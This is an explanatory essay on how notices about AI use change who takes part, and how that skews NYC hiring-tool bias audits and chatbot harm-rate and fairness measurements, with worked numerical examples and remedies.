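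The audit then gives an impact ratio of 1.0 under both notices. But among everyone invited, 25.8% of women and 30.2% of men pass under the human notice, so women's rate is 0.85 times men's. Under the AI notice, 34.7% of women and 23.9% of men pass, so women's rate is 1.45 times men's. The city's formula always divides by the higher rate, so if it covered everyone invited, men's impact ratio under the AI notice would be 0.69, well below four-fifths.

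The audit correctly reports that the tool treats the people it assesses equally. It cannot detect that the notice has changed who gets that far. The two parts combine by multiplication:

ratio among those invited = ratio of completion rates × ratio of selection rates

The city's audit covers only the last term.

### A fair tool that looks biased, and a biased tool that looks fair

In the first example, the tool still passed half of each group after some applicants left. Selection rates change if a notice deters mainly strong or mainly weak applicants.

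Suppose an employer invites 200 men and 200 women, and each group has 100 strong applicants and 100 weak ones. The tool passes 80% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones, so if everyone finishes, 50% of each group pass. Suppose a notice then deters half of the strong women and nobody else. Of the 150 remaining women, 40 strong and 20 weak ones pass, so women's selection rate is 40% and their impact ratio is 0.8 (40% divided by the men's 50%). If one more strong woman dropped out, the ratio would fall below the four-fifths threshold.

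The tool has not changed, and a strong woman who finishes is as likely to pass as a strong man, so an employer that adjusted the tool would not fix the cause of the low ratio. But the low ratio does reflect a real disadvantage, because only 60 of the 200 women invited now pass, compared with 100 of the 200 men. That ratio is 0.6, so the audit understates women's disadvantage in the whole process while wrongly suggesting that it comes from the tool.

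A changed applicant pool can also make a biased tool look fairer. Suppose the tool passes only 60% of strong women and 15% of weak women, three-quarters of the rates for equally good men. If everyone finishes, women's impact ratio is 0.75 and the audit reveals the problem. If a notice deters half of the weak women, the 150 women who remain pass at a rate of 45%, and the ratio rises to 0.9. The audit result improves, but the tool is as biased as before and fewer women pass.

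| Case | Women who finish | Men who finish | Women's selection rate | Men's selection rate | Women's rate ÷ men's, in the audit | Women's rate ÷ men's, among those invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web developer job, human notice | 51.6% | 60.4% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Web developer job, AI notice | 69.4% | 47.7% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Fair tool, half of strong women leave | 75% | 100% | 40% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
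| Biased tool, everyone finishes | 100% | 100% | 37.5% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Biased tool, half of weak women leave | 75% | 100% | 45% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.68 |

An audit based on scoring rates would give a slightly different result for the fair tool. Suppose the old pass mark was also the median score when everyone finished. Once 50 strong women leave, the median falls, and 15 people who were just below the old median are now above the new one. If those 15 have the same mix of men and women as everyone else below the old median, the impact ratio is 0.83 instead of 0.8.

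These examples exaggerate the likely effect of a notice. In the recorded interviews, the AI notice reduced the number of women who finished by only about 3%. If a notice drove away 3% of the 200 women in the example, and all six were strong, the fair tool's impact ratio would be 0.98. If it drove away one in six women, all of them strong, the ratio would be 0.88. A loss of one in six is roughly the largest fall consistent with the experiment's results for applicants as a whole. None of the hiring experiments found that a notice clearly changed the quality of the pool.

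A notice alone is therefore unlikely to push a fair tool below the four-fifths line, but a small change in the applicant pool is enough if the ratio is already close. For example, a tool with a ratio of 0.81 would fall just below 0.8 if the six strong female applicants left.

Impact ratios for small groups are even more sensitive to who applies. In the city's sample audit, the tool passes 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.79. If one of the ten who failed had never finished applying, the ratio would have been 0.84. An auditor may leave a group this small out of the impact ratios, because it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still publish the group's numbers.

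### How biased would a tool have to be to cancel the gain?

If an AI notice attracts women, an employer could end up with more women near the top of its ranking even if its tool is biased against them. Avery and colleagues used their web developer experiment to estimate how biased a tool would have to be to cancel this gain. Their tool scored men and women alike, so they simulated biases against women of 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% in its scores. They then recalculated women's share at each point in the ranking, assuming that human raters saw the biased scores.

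A bias of 25% was enough to leave women worse off than with no AI near the very top of the ranking, but not elsewhere in the upper half. Even a bias of 100% left more women in the middle than there would have been without AI. Bias did more damage near the top because women's gain from AI there depended more on its scores and less on their greater willingness to finish the interview, which the simulation kept fixed.

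The researchers call this a "back-of-the-envelope calculation", and it holds only if neither applicants nor raters react to the bias. That is reasonable for applicants, who knew nothing about how biased the tool was, but less certain for raters, who might trust the scores less if women's scores were suspiciously low. The raters also rarely copied the AI's scores, so any bias in those scores would have had less effect on the outcome. If a tool rejected people without human involvement, all of its bias would affect the outcome.

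The result depends even more on how strongly women respond to the notice. In the first example, the AI notice raised the ratio of women to men among those invited from 0.85 to 1.45, so the tool's impact ratio could fall to 0.59 before that ratio returned to 0.85. In the larger recorded-interview experiment, the impact ratio could fall only to about 0.96, so an employer should not expect women's applications to make up for a biased tool.

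Women's share of the ranking also doesn't measure whether the tool treats each woman fairly. The share can rise because more women apply, even if the tool lowers every woman's score.

### Recording every stage

The simplest remedy is to log who reached each stage (invited, opened the invitation, started, finished, passed by the tool, received an offer) and which notice each person saw. The employer can then calculate the ratio between groups at every stage. For the fair tool in the example, the ratio would be 0.75 at completion and 0.8 at selection, so the employer would know to investigate the invitation as well as the tool.

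The log is useful only if it records applicants' sex and race before they can drop out. Avery and colleagues collected this information in a short form, along with the CV, before applicants read who would evaluate them. An employer that asks only at the end of the interview will not know the sex or race of those who dropped out. In New York City, the department does not allow auditors to fill this gap with demographic data inferred from, for example, names or photographs.

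Federal guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations already call for employers to keep records showing the impact of their tests and other selection procedures by race, sex and ethnic group. For an employer that already uses recruitment software, also recording the stages between the invitation and the test would be a modest addition.

But if the notice is in the job advertisement, people can read it and leave before the log records them. New York City also allows an employer to post a general notice on its website without naming a particular job. That notice may have been posted long before the vacancy, in which case the employer has no earlier period without it to use as a comparison. A log also records when people left but not why, so it cannot separate the effect of the notice from the effect of a long interview.

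### Varying the notice at random

An employer can solve that problem by randomly varying the notice while keeping the interview and the tool the same. It can then compare completion rates, selection rates and impact ratios between applicants who read different notices.

An employer cannot lawfully withhold a required notice, but it can vary the wording, prominence or amount of detail above the legal minimum. New York City's law also allows a comparison between applicants who get a notice and applicants who don't, because the audit duty depends mainly on where the job is, while the notice duty covers only candidates who live in the city. A firm hiring for a Manhattan office could email the notice to every city resident and to a random half of the applicants from outside the city, as long as no other law entitles them to it. The result would apply to residents only if they react to the notice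 in the same way as applicants from outside.

The city's rule also requires employers to give notice ten business days before they use the tool, not ten business days before the interview. An employer therefore seems to be allowed to send some applicants the notice after they record their answers, then wait before scoring them. Those applicants would decide whether to take part and how to answer before reading the notice, but could still withdraw before the AI scored them. This would be a good experiment but a poor permanent policy, because applicants would learn about the AI too late to prepare.

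The main obstacle is the sample size required. Suppose a tool passes about half of each group and a notice lowers the impact ratio from 1.0 to 0.9. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, an employer would need about 11,000 completed applications, split evenly by sex and by whether applicants saw the notice. If 40% of those invited finish, it would have to invite about 28,000 people. Few employers could do this alone, but a vendor could run the experiment across many clients.

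Randomising who sees the notice lets auditors measure its total effect on the audit, including any change in how applicants describe themselves, but it does not show how the people who dropped out would have scored.

### Collecting the application first

One way to find out is to collect people's applications before they decide whether to submit them. Irlenbusch and colleagues did this in their paid application task and had every application scored, including those that people chose not to submit.

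This design showed that the people who apply are not always the strongest. Competitive men who applied were less likely to win than competitive men who held back, especially with a human evaluator, and this pattern disappeared when the AI made the decision. Changing the evaluator can therefore change how strong a group's applicants are relative to those who don't apply. This kind of change distorts an audit, and an employer that sees only submitted applications could not detect it.

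The method assumes that people would have written the same application if they had known who would read it. Participants wrote one application for all four evaluators, so they could not tailor it to the AI. This design isolates the effect of who applies but misses any change in how applicants present themselves.

It is also difficult to use in real hiring. If the tool scores CVs, the employer may already have the CVs of people who dropped out later. If the tool scores interviews, the employer would have to ask everyone to record one before showing them the notice. People who would have left at the start would waste half an hour, and some would stay only because they had already done the work. Scoring someone who has withdrawn also raises questions of consent, even if the employer uses the score only for the audit.

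### Reweighting the people who stayed

An employer that knows something about the people who left can give more weight to similar people who stayed. In the fair-tool example, half of the strong women dropped out, so each remaining strong woman counts twice. The weighted selection rate for women is 50%, and the impact ratio returns to 1.0. For the biased tool, each remaining weak woman counts twice, and the ratio falls from 0.9 back to 0.75, so the bias is visible again.

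Both corrections work perfectly because the example assumes that the employer knows who is strong. In practice, the employer has to rely on information such as education and experience. Suppose 80% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones have a degree, and the employer reweights the women by degree. The fair tool's impact ratio rises only from 0.8 to 0.87, which corrects about a third of the error, because some of the strong women who left had no degree and some of the women with degrees who stayed are weak.

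Reweighting assumes that applicants who left would have passed at the same rate as applicants with the same recorded traits who stayed. The employer cannot check this assumption from the audit data. It may be wrong if, for example, the women who left were the ones who expected to do poorly on camera.

The experiments give some reason to think that dropout did not skew the applicant pool on traits that appear on a CV. Avery and colleagues found that people who dropped out of the web developer interview had similar qualifications under both notices, as did those who finished. At micro1, such traits explained almost none of the variation in who dropped out. Reweighting by those traits would therefore change very little, and the error would remain if the people who left differed in some other way, such as confidence or the quality of their current job.

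The correction also depends on which traits the employer uses to reweight applicants. If one is a score from another biased tool, that tool may have rated strong female applicants as weak, which would carry its bias into the corrected audit.

### How bad could it be?

An auditor can calculate the range of possible selection rates without guessing how the people who left would have scored. The lowest rate assumes that they would all have failed, and the highest assumes that they would all have passed.

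Under the AI notice for the web developer job, 34.7% of the women invited finished and passed, and 30.6% did not finish. If everyone had finished, the pass rate would have been between 34.7% and 65.3% for women and between 23.9% and 76.2% for men. Women's rate could therefore have been anywhere from 0.46 to 2.74 times men's. The audit's ratio of 1.0 is compatible with severe bias against either sex in the full pool.

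If the completion rate were 40% for both sexes, as in the recorded interviews, the range would be wider, from 0.25 to 4. These limits don't include chance variation, which would widen the range further.

If we assume that the people who dropped out of the web developer interview would have passed at a rate between 40% and 60%, the range for the ratio narrows to 0.85 to 1.19. To conclude that both sexes are at or above the four-fifths line, an auditor needs to be confident only that the dropouts of each sex would have passed at a rate between 37% and 63%. Whether that is believable depends on what the employer knows about the dropouts, but readers can at least see the assumption and disagree with it.

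Worst-case bounds are more useful when few people are missing. The city's sample audit leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown, about 9% of everyone the tool assessed. Even if the sex of all 250 were unknown and their results were as unfavourable to women as possible, women's impact ratio would fall only from 0.98 to 0.81. Having fewer dropouts, perhaps by shortening the interview, may therefore improve an audit more than any statistical adjustment.

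### What can tests with invented CVs detect?

An auditor can avoid self-selection by inventing the applicants. The usual method is to submit pairs of CVs to the tool that differ only in a detail that suggests sex or race, such as the name. If the tool scores "Emily" lower than "Daniel", it is reacting to the name or to something it associates with the name. A disclosure notice cannot affect the result, because invented applicants cannot withdraw or rewrite their CVs in response.

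But a test using CVs that differ only in name misses indirect bias. Suppose a tool passes 50% of applicants with unbroken careers and 20% of those with a career gap, and 30% of women and 10% of men have a gap. In every matched pair, both CVs have a gap or neither does, so the test finds equal pass rates for women and men, a ratio of 1.0. Among real applicants, 41% of women and 47% of men would pass, a ratio of 0.87. To find this effect, the auditor would have to vary the career gap as well as the name, and know how common gaps are among real men and women.

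Auditors also cannot use invented CVs to learn who decides not to apply or how people present themselves to an AI. Language models tend to favour machine-written CVs, so a test in which a model wrote every CV would miss any disadvantage for groups that use language models less. To test interview software, the auditor would need actors or synthetic voices, which makes it much harder to vary only sex or race.

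In New York City, employers can rely on an audit that uses invented applicants, or any other "test data", only if there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit. The city has set no standards for test data, although the published summary must explain where the data came from and why the auditor used them. The law therefore favours audits that self-selection can distort, but with good reason, since data on real applicants can reveal indirect bias that matched pairs would miss.

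The law sets only minimum requirements, so an auditor can both calculate impact ratios for real applicants and test the tool on a fixed set of invented CVs. If women's impact ratio falls after an employer changes its notice, but the invented CVs still get the same scores, the cause is probably a change in who applied or how they answered. If those scores change too, someone has altered the tool.

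## What does this mean for testing chatbots already in use?

A notice can change a chatbot's measured safety or fairness without changing the chatbot, because developers test it largely on conversations that people chose to have. Researchers have found that people make different choices when they know an AI will learn from those choices, and that the users whose conversations researchers can publish differ from typical users. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of a notice on the harm rate or fairness score of a chatbot in use, so the calculations of that effect below use invented figures.

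Other notices matter here besides the interaction notice. A company may also tell users that it stores their conversations, reviews them, trains new models on them or checks users' ages. Unlike the customers who hung up after being told they were talking to a sales bot, people who read such a notice may already have known that they were talking to a machine, but they learn from it who else might see what they type.

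### Where do the conversations come from?

Company logs are the largest source. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, for example, draws on 1.5 million conversations. Outside researchers rarely get such logs, so many use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) gathered them in a little over a year by offering free access to OpenAI's models, with no account, to anyone who agreed to share their conversations.

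Other researchers pay people to donate their chat histories. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses 202,590 conversations from 1,252 online workers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In user studies, researchers recruit people to talk to a chatbot and record the conversations. Researchers also study complaints. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), for example, uses social media posts to track harms from AI.

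| Source | What people learn, and when | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Company logs | General terms and privacy settings, usually when they sign up | People who don't use the product, and users whose data the company excludes |
| WildChat | Before their first message, that others may publish their conversations | Everyone who refused |
| Donated histories | After most of the conversations, how researchers will protect and use them | People unwilling to hand over their history for the payment |
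| User studies | Before they start, that researchers will collect their messages | People without the time or interest, and sometimes messages that participants remove |
| Complaints | Usually nothing, because no researcher approached them | People who did not notice a problem or did not post about it |

Studies of chatbot use differ in whom they include, what they tell participants and how much control participants have over their data. OpenAI's usage study did not count under-18s, according to Slashdot. WildChat's users had to accept a page of terms and confirm in a second window that their data "may be published or shared". *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that some typed sensitive information anyway. According to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), the online workers in the four-country panel read that software would remove names and contact details on their own device, that the researchers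 would never publish raw conversations, and that they could withdraw. In one user study, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), participants could also delete individual messages before the analysis.

The biases a consent request can introduce depend on when people see it. WildChat asked for consent before people started chatting, so its consent screens could affect both who took part and what they typed. Asking people to donate old conversations can affect who takes part, but not what they wrote.

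People who never use chatbots are missing from almost all of this evidence. In September 2025, *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) found that fewer than 5% of 500 Americans recruited through Prolific had never used a chatbot, compared with 66% of Americans in a survey it cites. The national figure has probably fallen since, but a developer's logs still can't show how a chatbot would serve people who have never used it.

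### Do people who consent differ from other users?

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, between WildChat and the logs of about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat's users resembled Copilot's most active users much more than its typical ones. By the end of the periods studied, users asked for a piece of text in 55% of WildChat conversations, compared with 12% on Copilot. Simple factual questions made up 17% of conversations on WildChat and 49% on Copilot.

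Consent is only one possible cause. WildChat also offered free access to models that otherwise cost money, on a website popular with programmers, while Copilot was part of a search engine. Hicke and Tomlinson mainly attribute the difference to the website. Their comparison is a good reason not to treat WildChat as typical, but it can't show how many people declined to take part because of the consent screens.

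The collections also differ widely in how much harmful content they contain. Zhao and colleagues ran the same automatic filter over several of them. It flagged 6.05% of users' messages in WildChat, 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, also from a public chatbot site, and 0.16% in ShareGPT, a set of conversations people chose to post online. Because people wrote these messages, differences between the chatbots can explain only part of the nearly fortyfold gap between WildChat and ShareGPT. The researchers suspect that anonymity drew people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site that requires registration.

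The newest public version, WildChat-4.8M, would give a very different figure because it contains only conversations that had not been flagged as toxic (*Worth the Wait?*, 2026). A harm rate calculated from it mostly measures harmful content the filters missed.

Two studies compared donors with non-donors from the same group. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) invited 767 people who had already shared their ChatGPT histories to donate a second kind of record. The 425 who donated had used ChatGPT about as often as the 342 who did not, with medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day. This is reassuring only about the second request, because anyone put off by the first was not invited to the second.

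*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found clearer differences between people who donated their conversations and those who didn't, among users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. The 237 donors were more likely to be single, had used the service for longer, reported lower well-being and said they confided in the chatbot more. (The paper's text and table conflict on whether donors used the service more or less intensively.) Participants could remove sensitive passages first, which may have made users who confided more willing to donate. A developer therefore can't assume that people with the most private conversations will always refuse consent, making chatbot use look tamer than it is.

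### Do people type different things when someone may be reading?

Some people say they censor themselves when someone else might read their chats, but the evidence is thin. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) describes people who share one chatbot account and soften or delete sensitive questions because the others might look. A company's monitoring notice could have a weaker effect, since people may be less embarrassed if a stranger at the company reads their questions than if a flatmate does.

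In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said that using a privacy panel inside a chatbot had made them more careful about what they submit. One had begun to remove or fake private details. A user who invents a different age or illness may get an answer that is wrong for her, and a reviewer reading the log would not notice because the answer fits the details she gave. But participants reported these changes themselves after a study about privacy, and the panel did much more than display a notice.

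There appears to be no comparable experiment on age checks. A check is meant to change who uses the service, so the logs will change if it works at all. We don't know how many adults leave because they don't want to prove their age, or what they would have asked.

### What changes when people know they are training an AI?

The best evidence that a notice about data use changes behaviour comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments using this game, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. The researchers told only some participants that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Those participants rejected more unfair offers than the rest, even though this cost them money.

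An earlier paper by the same team, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), gives detailed figures for two experiments of this kind. Participants responded to 24 proposed splits of $10, each offering them between $1 and $6. Half the proposals supposedly came from an AI and half from other people. In the training group, a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" appeared in every round.

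Among the 213 people in the first experiment, the training group accepted fewer offers of $3 or less than the control group (p = 0.01) but about as many of the fairer ones. The second experiment, with 335 people, added a training group who knew that only other people would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face it themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than the control group (p < 0.001). The test results imply that a randomly chosen person from a training group accepted fewer unfair offers than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 60% of the time in the first experiment and about two-thirds of the time in the second.

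Unlike most of the hiring experiments, these experiments had a comparison group that was told nothing. But the bonus was only 5% of the earnings from one randomly chosen round, so refusing $3 cost a participant at most 15 cents. The reminder in every round was also far more prominent than a line in a chatbot's terms of service.

The reason people changed their behavior is less clear. They may have wanted to make the AI fair, but Kool told Washington University in St. Louis that they "could just be taking the easy way out" by following an impulse to refuse a bad deal. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), a follow-up with three experiments, supports the second explanation. Participants still rejected low offers, even though they could have earned more, both then and later, by teaching the AI to accept them.

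The most useful follow-up for regulators is *Opting In?* (2026), in which Treiman, Ho and Kool let people choose whether to contribute to AI training and whether to read how it would use their data. Most agreed to contribute, and most skipped the information. Those who agreed without reading it played much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. Because people chose whether to read, those who did may already have cared more about fairness. Still, the result suggests that an ordinary consent box, which few people read, would change the average conversation very little. In a second experiment, people spent about as long reading a detailed notice as a brief one, and their behaviour changed by about the same amount.

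### How does this get into training data and test data?

Suppose, with invented figures, that people normally accept 60% of $2 offers but only 45% when a notice tells them an AI is learning from their choices. A developer trains a model on choices made after the notice, and the model learns to predict 45%. The developer then tests it on choices held back from the same collection. The test shows no error because the notice affected both the training and test data, but the model's prediction is 15 percentage points too low for people who are not teaching it.

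Similarly, a chatbot user who knows that her ratings will train the next model might reward answers that agree with her politics instead of answers that helped her. This is an inference from the game and may be wrong, since someone who urgently needs a spreadsheet formula has little reason to think about training.

Withdrawing the notice may not immediately restore the old behaviour. In the 2024 experiments, participants who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers when they played again, even after learning that their choices would no longer train one. A developer that wants an unaffected comparison group would need users who had never seen the notice.

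Training AI on people's work can also change who contributes. In 2020 the photo site Unsplash released a dataset based on 25,000 of its images for uses that included commercial AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers whose work was in the dataset with others on the site. Photographers in the dataset left at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed uploaded about 40% less per month. Professionals and successful photographers reacted most. New uploads also became less varied and less novel, mainly because different people were contributing. Most chatbot users, unlike photographers, don't have a living to protect from AI, so the effect on them may differ in size.

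### Would a notice change a fairness test?

A chatbot has no selection rate, so developers compare the answers that different groups get. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI by changing only the user's name. They had the model answer the first message of a real conversation as if the user were called, say, Mary and then John, and repeated this across many messages and names.

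Another model, GPT-4o, then read each pair of answers without knowing which was which, and judged whether the difference fitted a harmful stereotype. Advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor would count. Since answers vary by chance, the opposite pair will sometimes appear too, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes. For a message *x*, call the result *h*(*x*). The overall score is

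*H* = the average of *h*(*x*) over all the messages in the sample.

For gender, *H* was below 0.1% on random English messages for every model tested. It was higher for open-ended tasks, and exceeded 2% when the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote stories. Answer quality did not differ significantly by gender or race. GPT-4o's judgements correlated well with human raters' for gender (0.86) but much less well for stereotypes about Hispanic users (0.34), so the results on race are less certain. The private messages came only from paying subscribers, and only from data the company had permission to analyse.

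*H* is an average over everything people ask, so it can change when they ask for different things. Suppose 5% of messages ask for stories, women send most of these, and *h* is 2% for stories and 0.05% for everything else. *H* is then about 0.15%. If a notice about training drives away half of the users who ask for stories, stories fall to 2.6% of messages and *H* falls to 0.10%. The score improves by a third, but women who still ask for stories get the same treatment as before. Publishing the score for each task, as Eloundou and colleagues do, avoids most of this problem.

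The name test has a different weakness if one group starts to write differently. Suppose immigrants respond to a monitoring notice by leaving their visa status out of legal questions, and get vaguer advice as a result. Comparing the answers each group actually received would show a gap, but the name test would not, because it sends the same message under both names. Both results would be correct, but only the comparison of actual answers would reflect the notice's effect on these users. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses differences in writing style and topic.

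Newer tests address some of this. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) proposes asking the same question in different dialects and comparing the quality of the answers. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) attaches different identities to the same prompts and compares refusals and tone. Because the prompts are fixed, like the invented CVs in a hiring audit, a disclosure notice can't change the results, but the tests also can't show whether real users have changed what they ask.

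### A falling harm rate with an unchanged model

The measured rate of a rare harm is especially sensitive to which users leave. Suppose users seek help with something harmful in 2 of every 10,000 conversations. A notice that the company monitors conversations then drives away half of those users and a tenth of the rest. One harmful conversation remains among about 8,999, so the measured rate falls to about 1.1 per 10,000, even though the model would still give the same answer to the same request.

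The general rule is

new rate ≈ old rate × (share of harmful conversations that remain ÷ share of other conversations that remain),

which here is 2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.9. If both kinds fell by the same proportion, the rate would not move. If the notice instead put off half of the ordinary users and only a tenth of those seeking harm, the rate would rise to 3.6 per 10,000, although there would be fewer harmful conversations than before.

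Counting only the occasions when the model helps does not solve the problem. Suppose the two harm-seekers make one request each. The model helps clumsy people like the first 5% of the time and people like the second, who are skilled at getting round its safeguards, 50% of the time. On average it helps with 27.5% of harmful requests. If the notice deters only the clumsy one, that figure rises to 50%, and the model looks much worse although it hasn't changed. The expected number of harmful answers falls only from 0.55 to 0.50, so halving the harmful requests prevents less than a tenth of the harmful answers.

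Such changes are also hard to detect. Even with perfect labels, a developer would need about 310,000 conversations before the notice and as many after it to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 2 harmful conversations per 10,000 from a rate of 1.1. Real filters also make mistakes. In WildChat, one filter flagged 8.1% of users' messages and another flagged 6.1%, but both flagged only 3.7%. If a filter caught every harmful conversation but also wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand, the measured rate in the example would start at 12 per 10,000 and fall only to 11.1.

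### Isn't deterrence a good thing?

If the notice makes someone give up on a harmful plan, the fall in the rate reflects a real benefit, and the developer deserves credit for it. But the developer should describe the benefit as deterrence, because a buyer who installs the same model without the notice won't get it.

The benefit also depends on where the deterred people go. Suppose the original chatbot would have helped with 10% of their requests, and another service helps with 40%. If more than a quarter of them switch to that service, total harm rises. No study here has followed harm-seeking users from one chatbot to another. The closest evidence comes from WildChat, which Zhao and colleagues suspect attracted people who were avoiding services that require registration. The Unsplash photographers, by contrast, did not change their activity on Instagram, so there was no sign that they moved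 their work there.

Deterrence can also do harm. In the example, the notice deters about 1,000 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Some of the harmless ones might have been about debt, abuse or a frightening symptom, which people have good reasons to keep private. Losing those conversations does harm if the chatbot would have given better help than the person's next choice.

### What should a developer publish?

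A harm rate is hard to interpret without the counts behind it. A developer should publish the numbers of harmful conversations, total conversations and users for each period, along with the wording and start date of every notice about monitoring, training or age. Readers could then see whether a lower rate came with a sudden loss of users. The developer should also state which conversations it left out, such as those of minors, people who opted out of analysis, or speakers of languages its filter handles badly.

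Measuring the share of messages flagged separately for users' requests and the chatbot's answers would help distinguish a change in users from a change in the model. In WildChat's first two months, the filters flagged a larger share of the chatbot's messages than of the users' messages. This reversed after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to an update by OpenAI. A single combined rate would not have shown the reversal. Running a fixed set of test prompts before and after each notice would be a further check, as long as the developer keeps the prompts out of its training data.

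Developers also need separate figures for new and existing users. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users hardly changed their habits over six months, and that most of the change in the overall figures came from new users. A developer that looked only at overall figures could easily mistake a change caused by new users for an effect of its notice.

The corrections used for hiring audits are less helpful here. Reweighting needs information about the people who left, which an anonymous service lacks. Worst-case bounds are almost useless for rare events. In the example, about 1,001 of the original 10,000 conversations are missing, so the harm rate across the original 10,000 could be anywhere from 1 to about 1,002 per 10,000.

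As in hiring, a developer can learn more by varying the notice at random. It should then publish how many people stopped using the service under each version and the harm rate among those who stayed.
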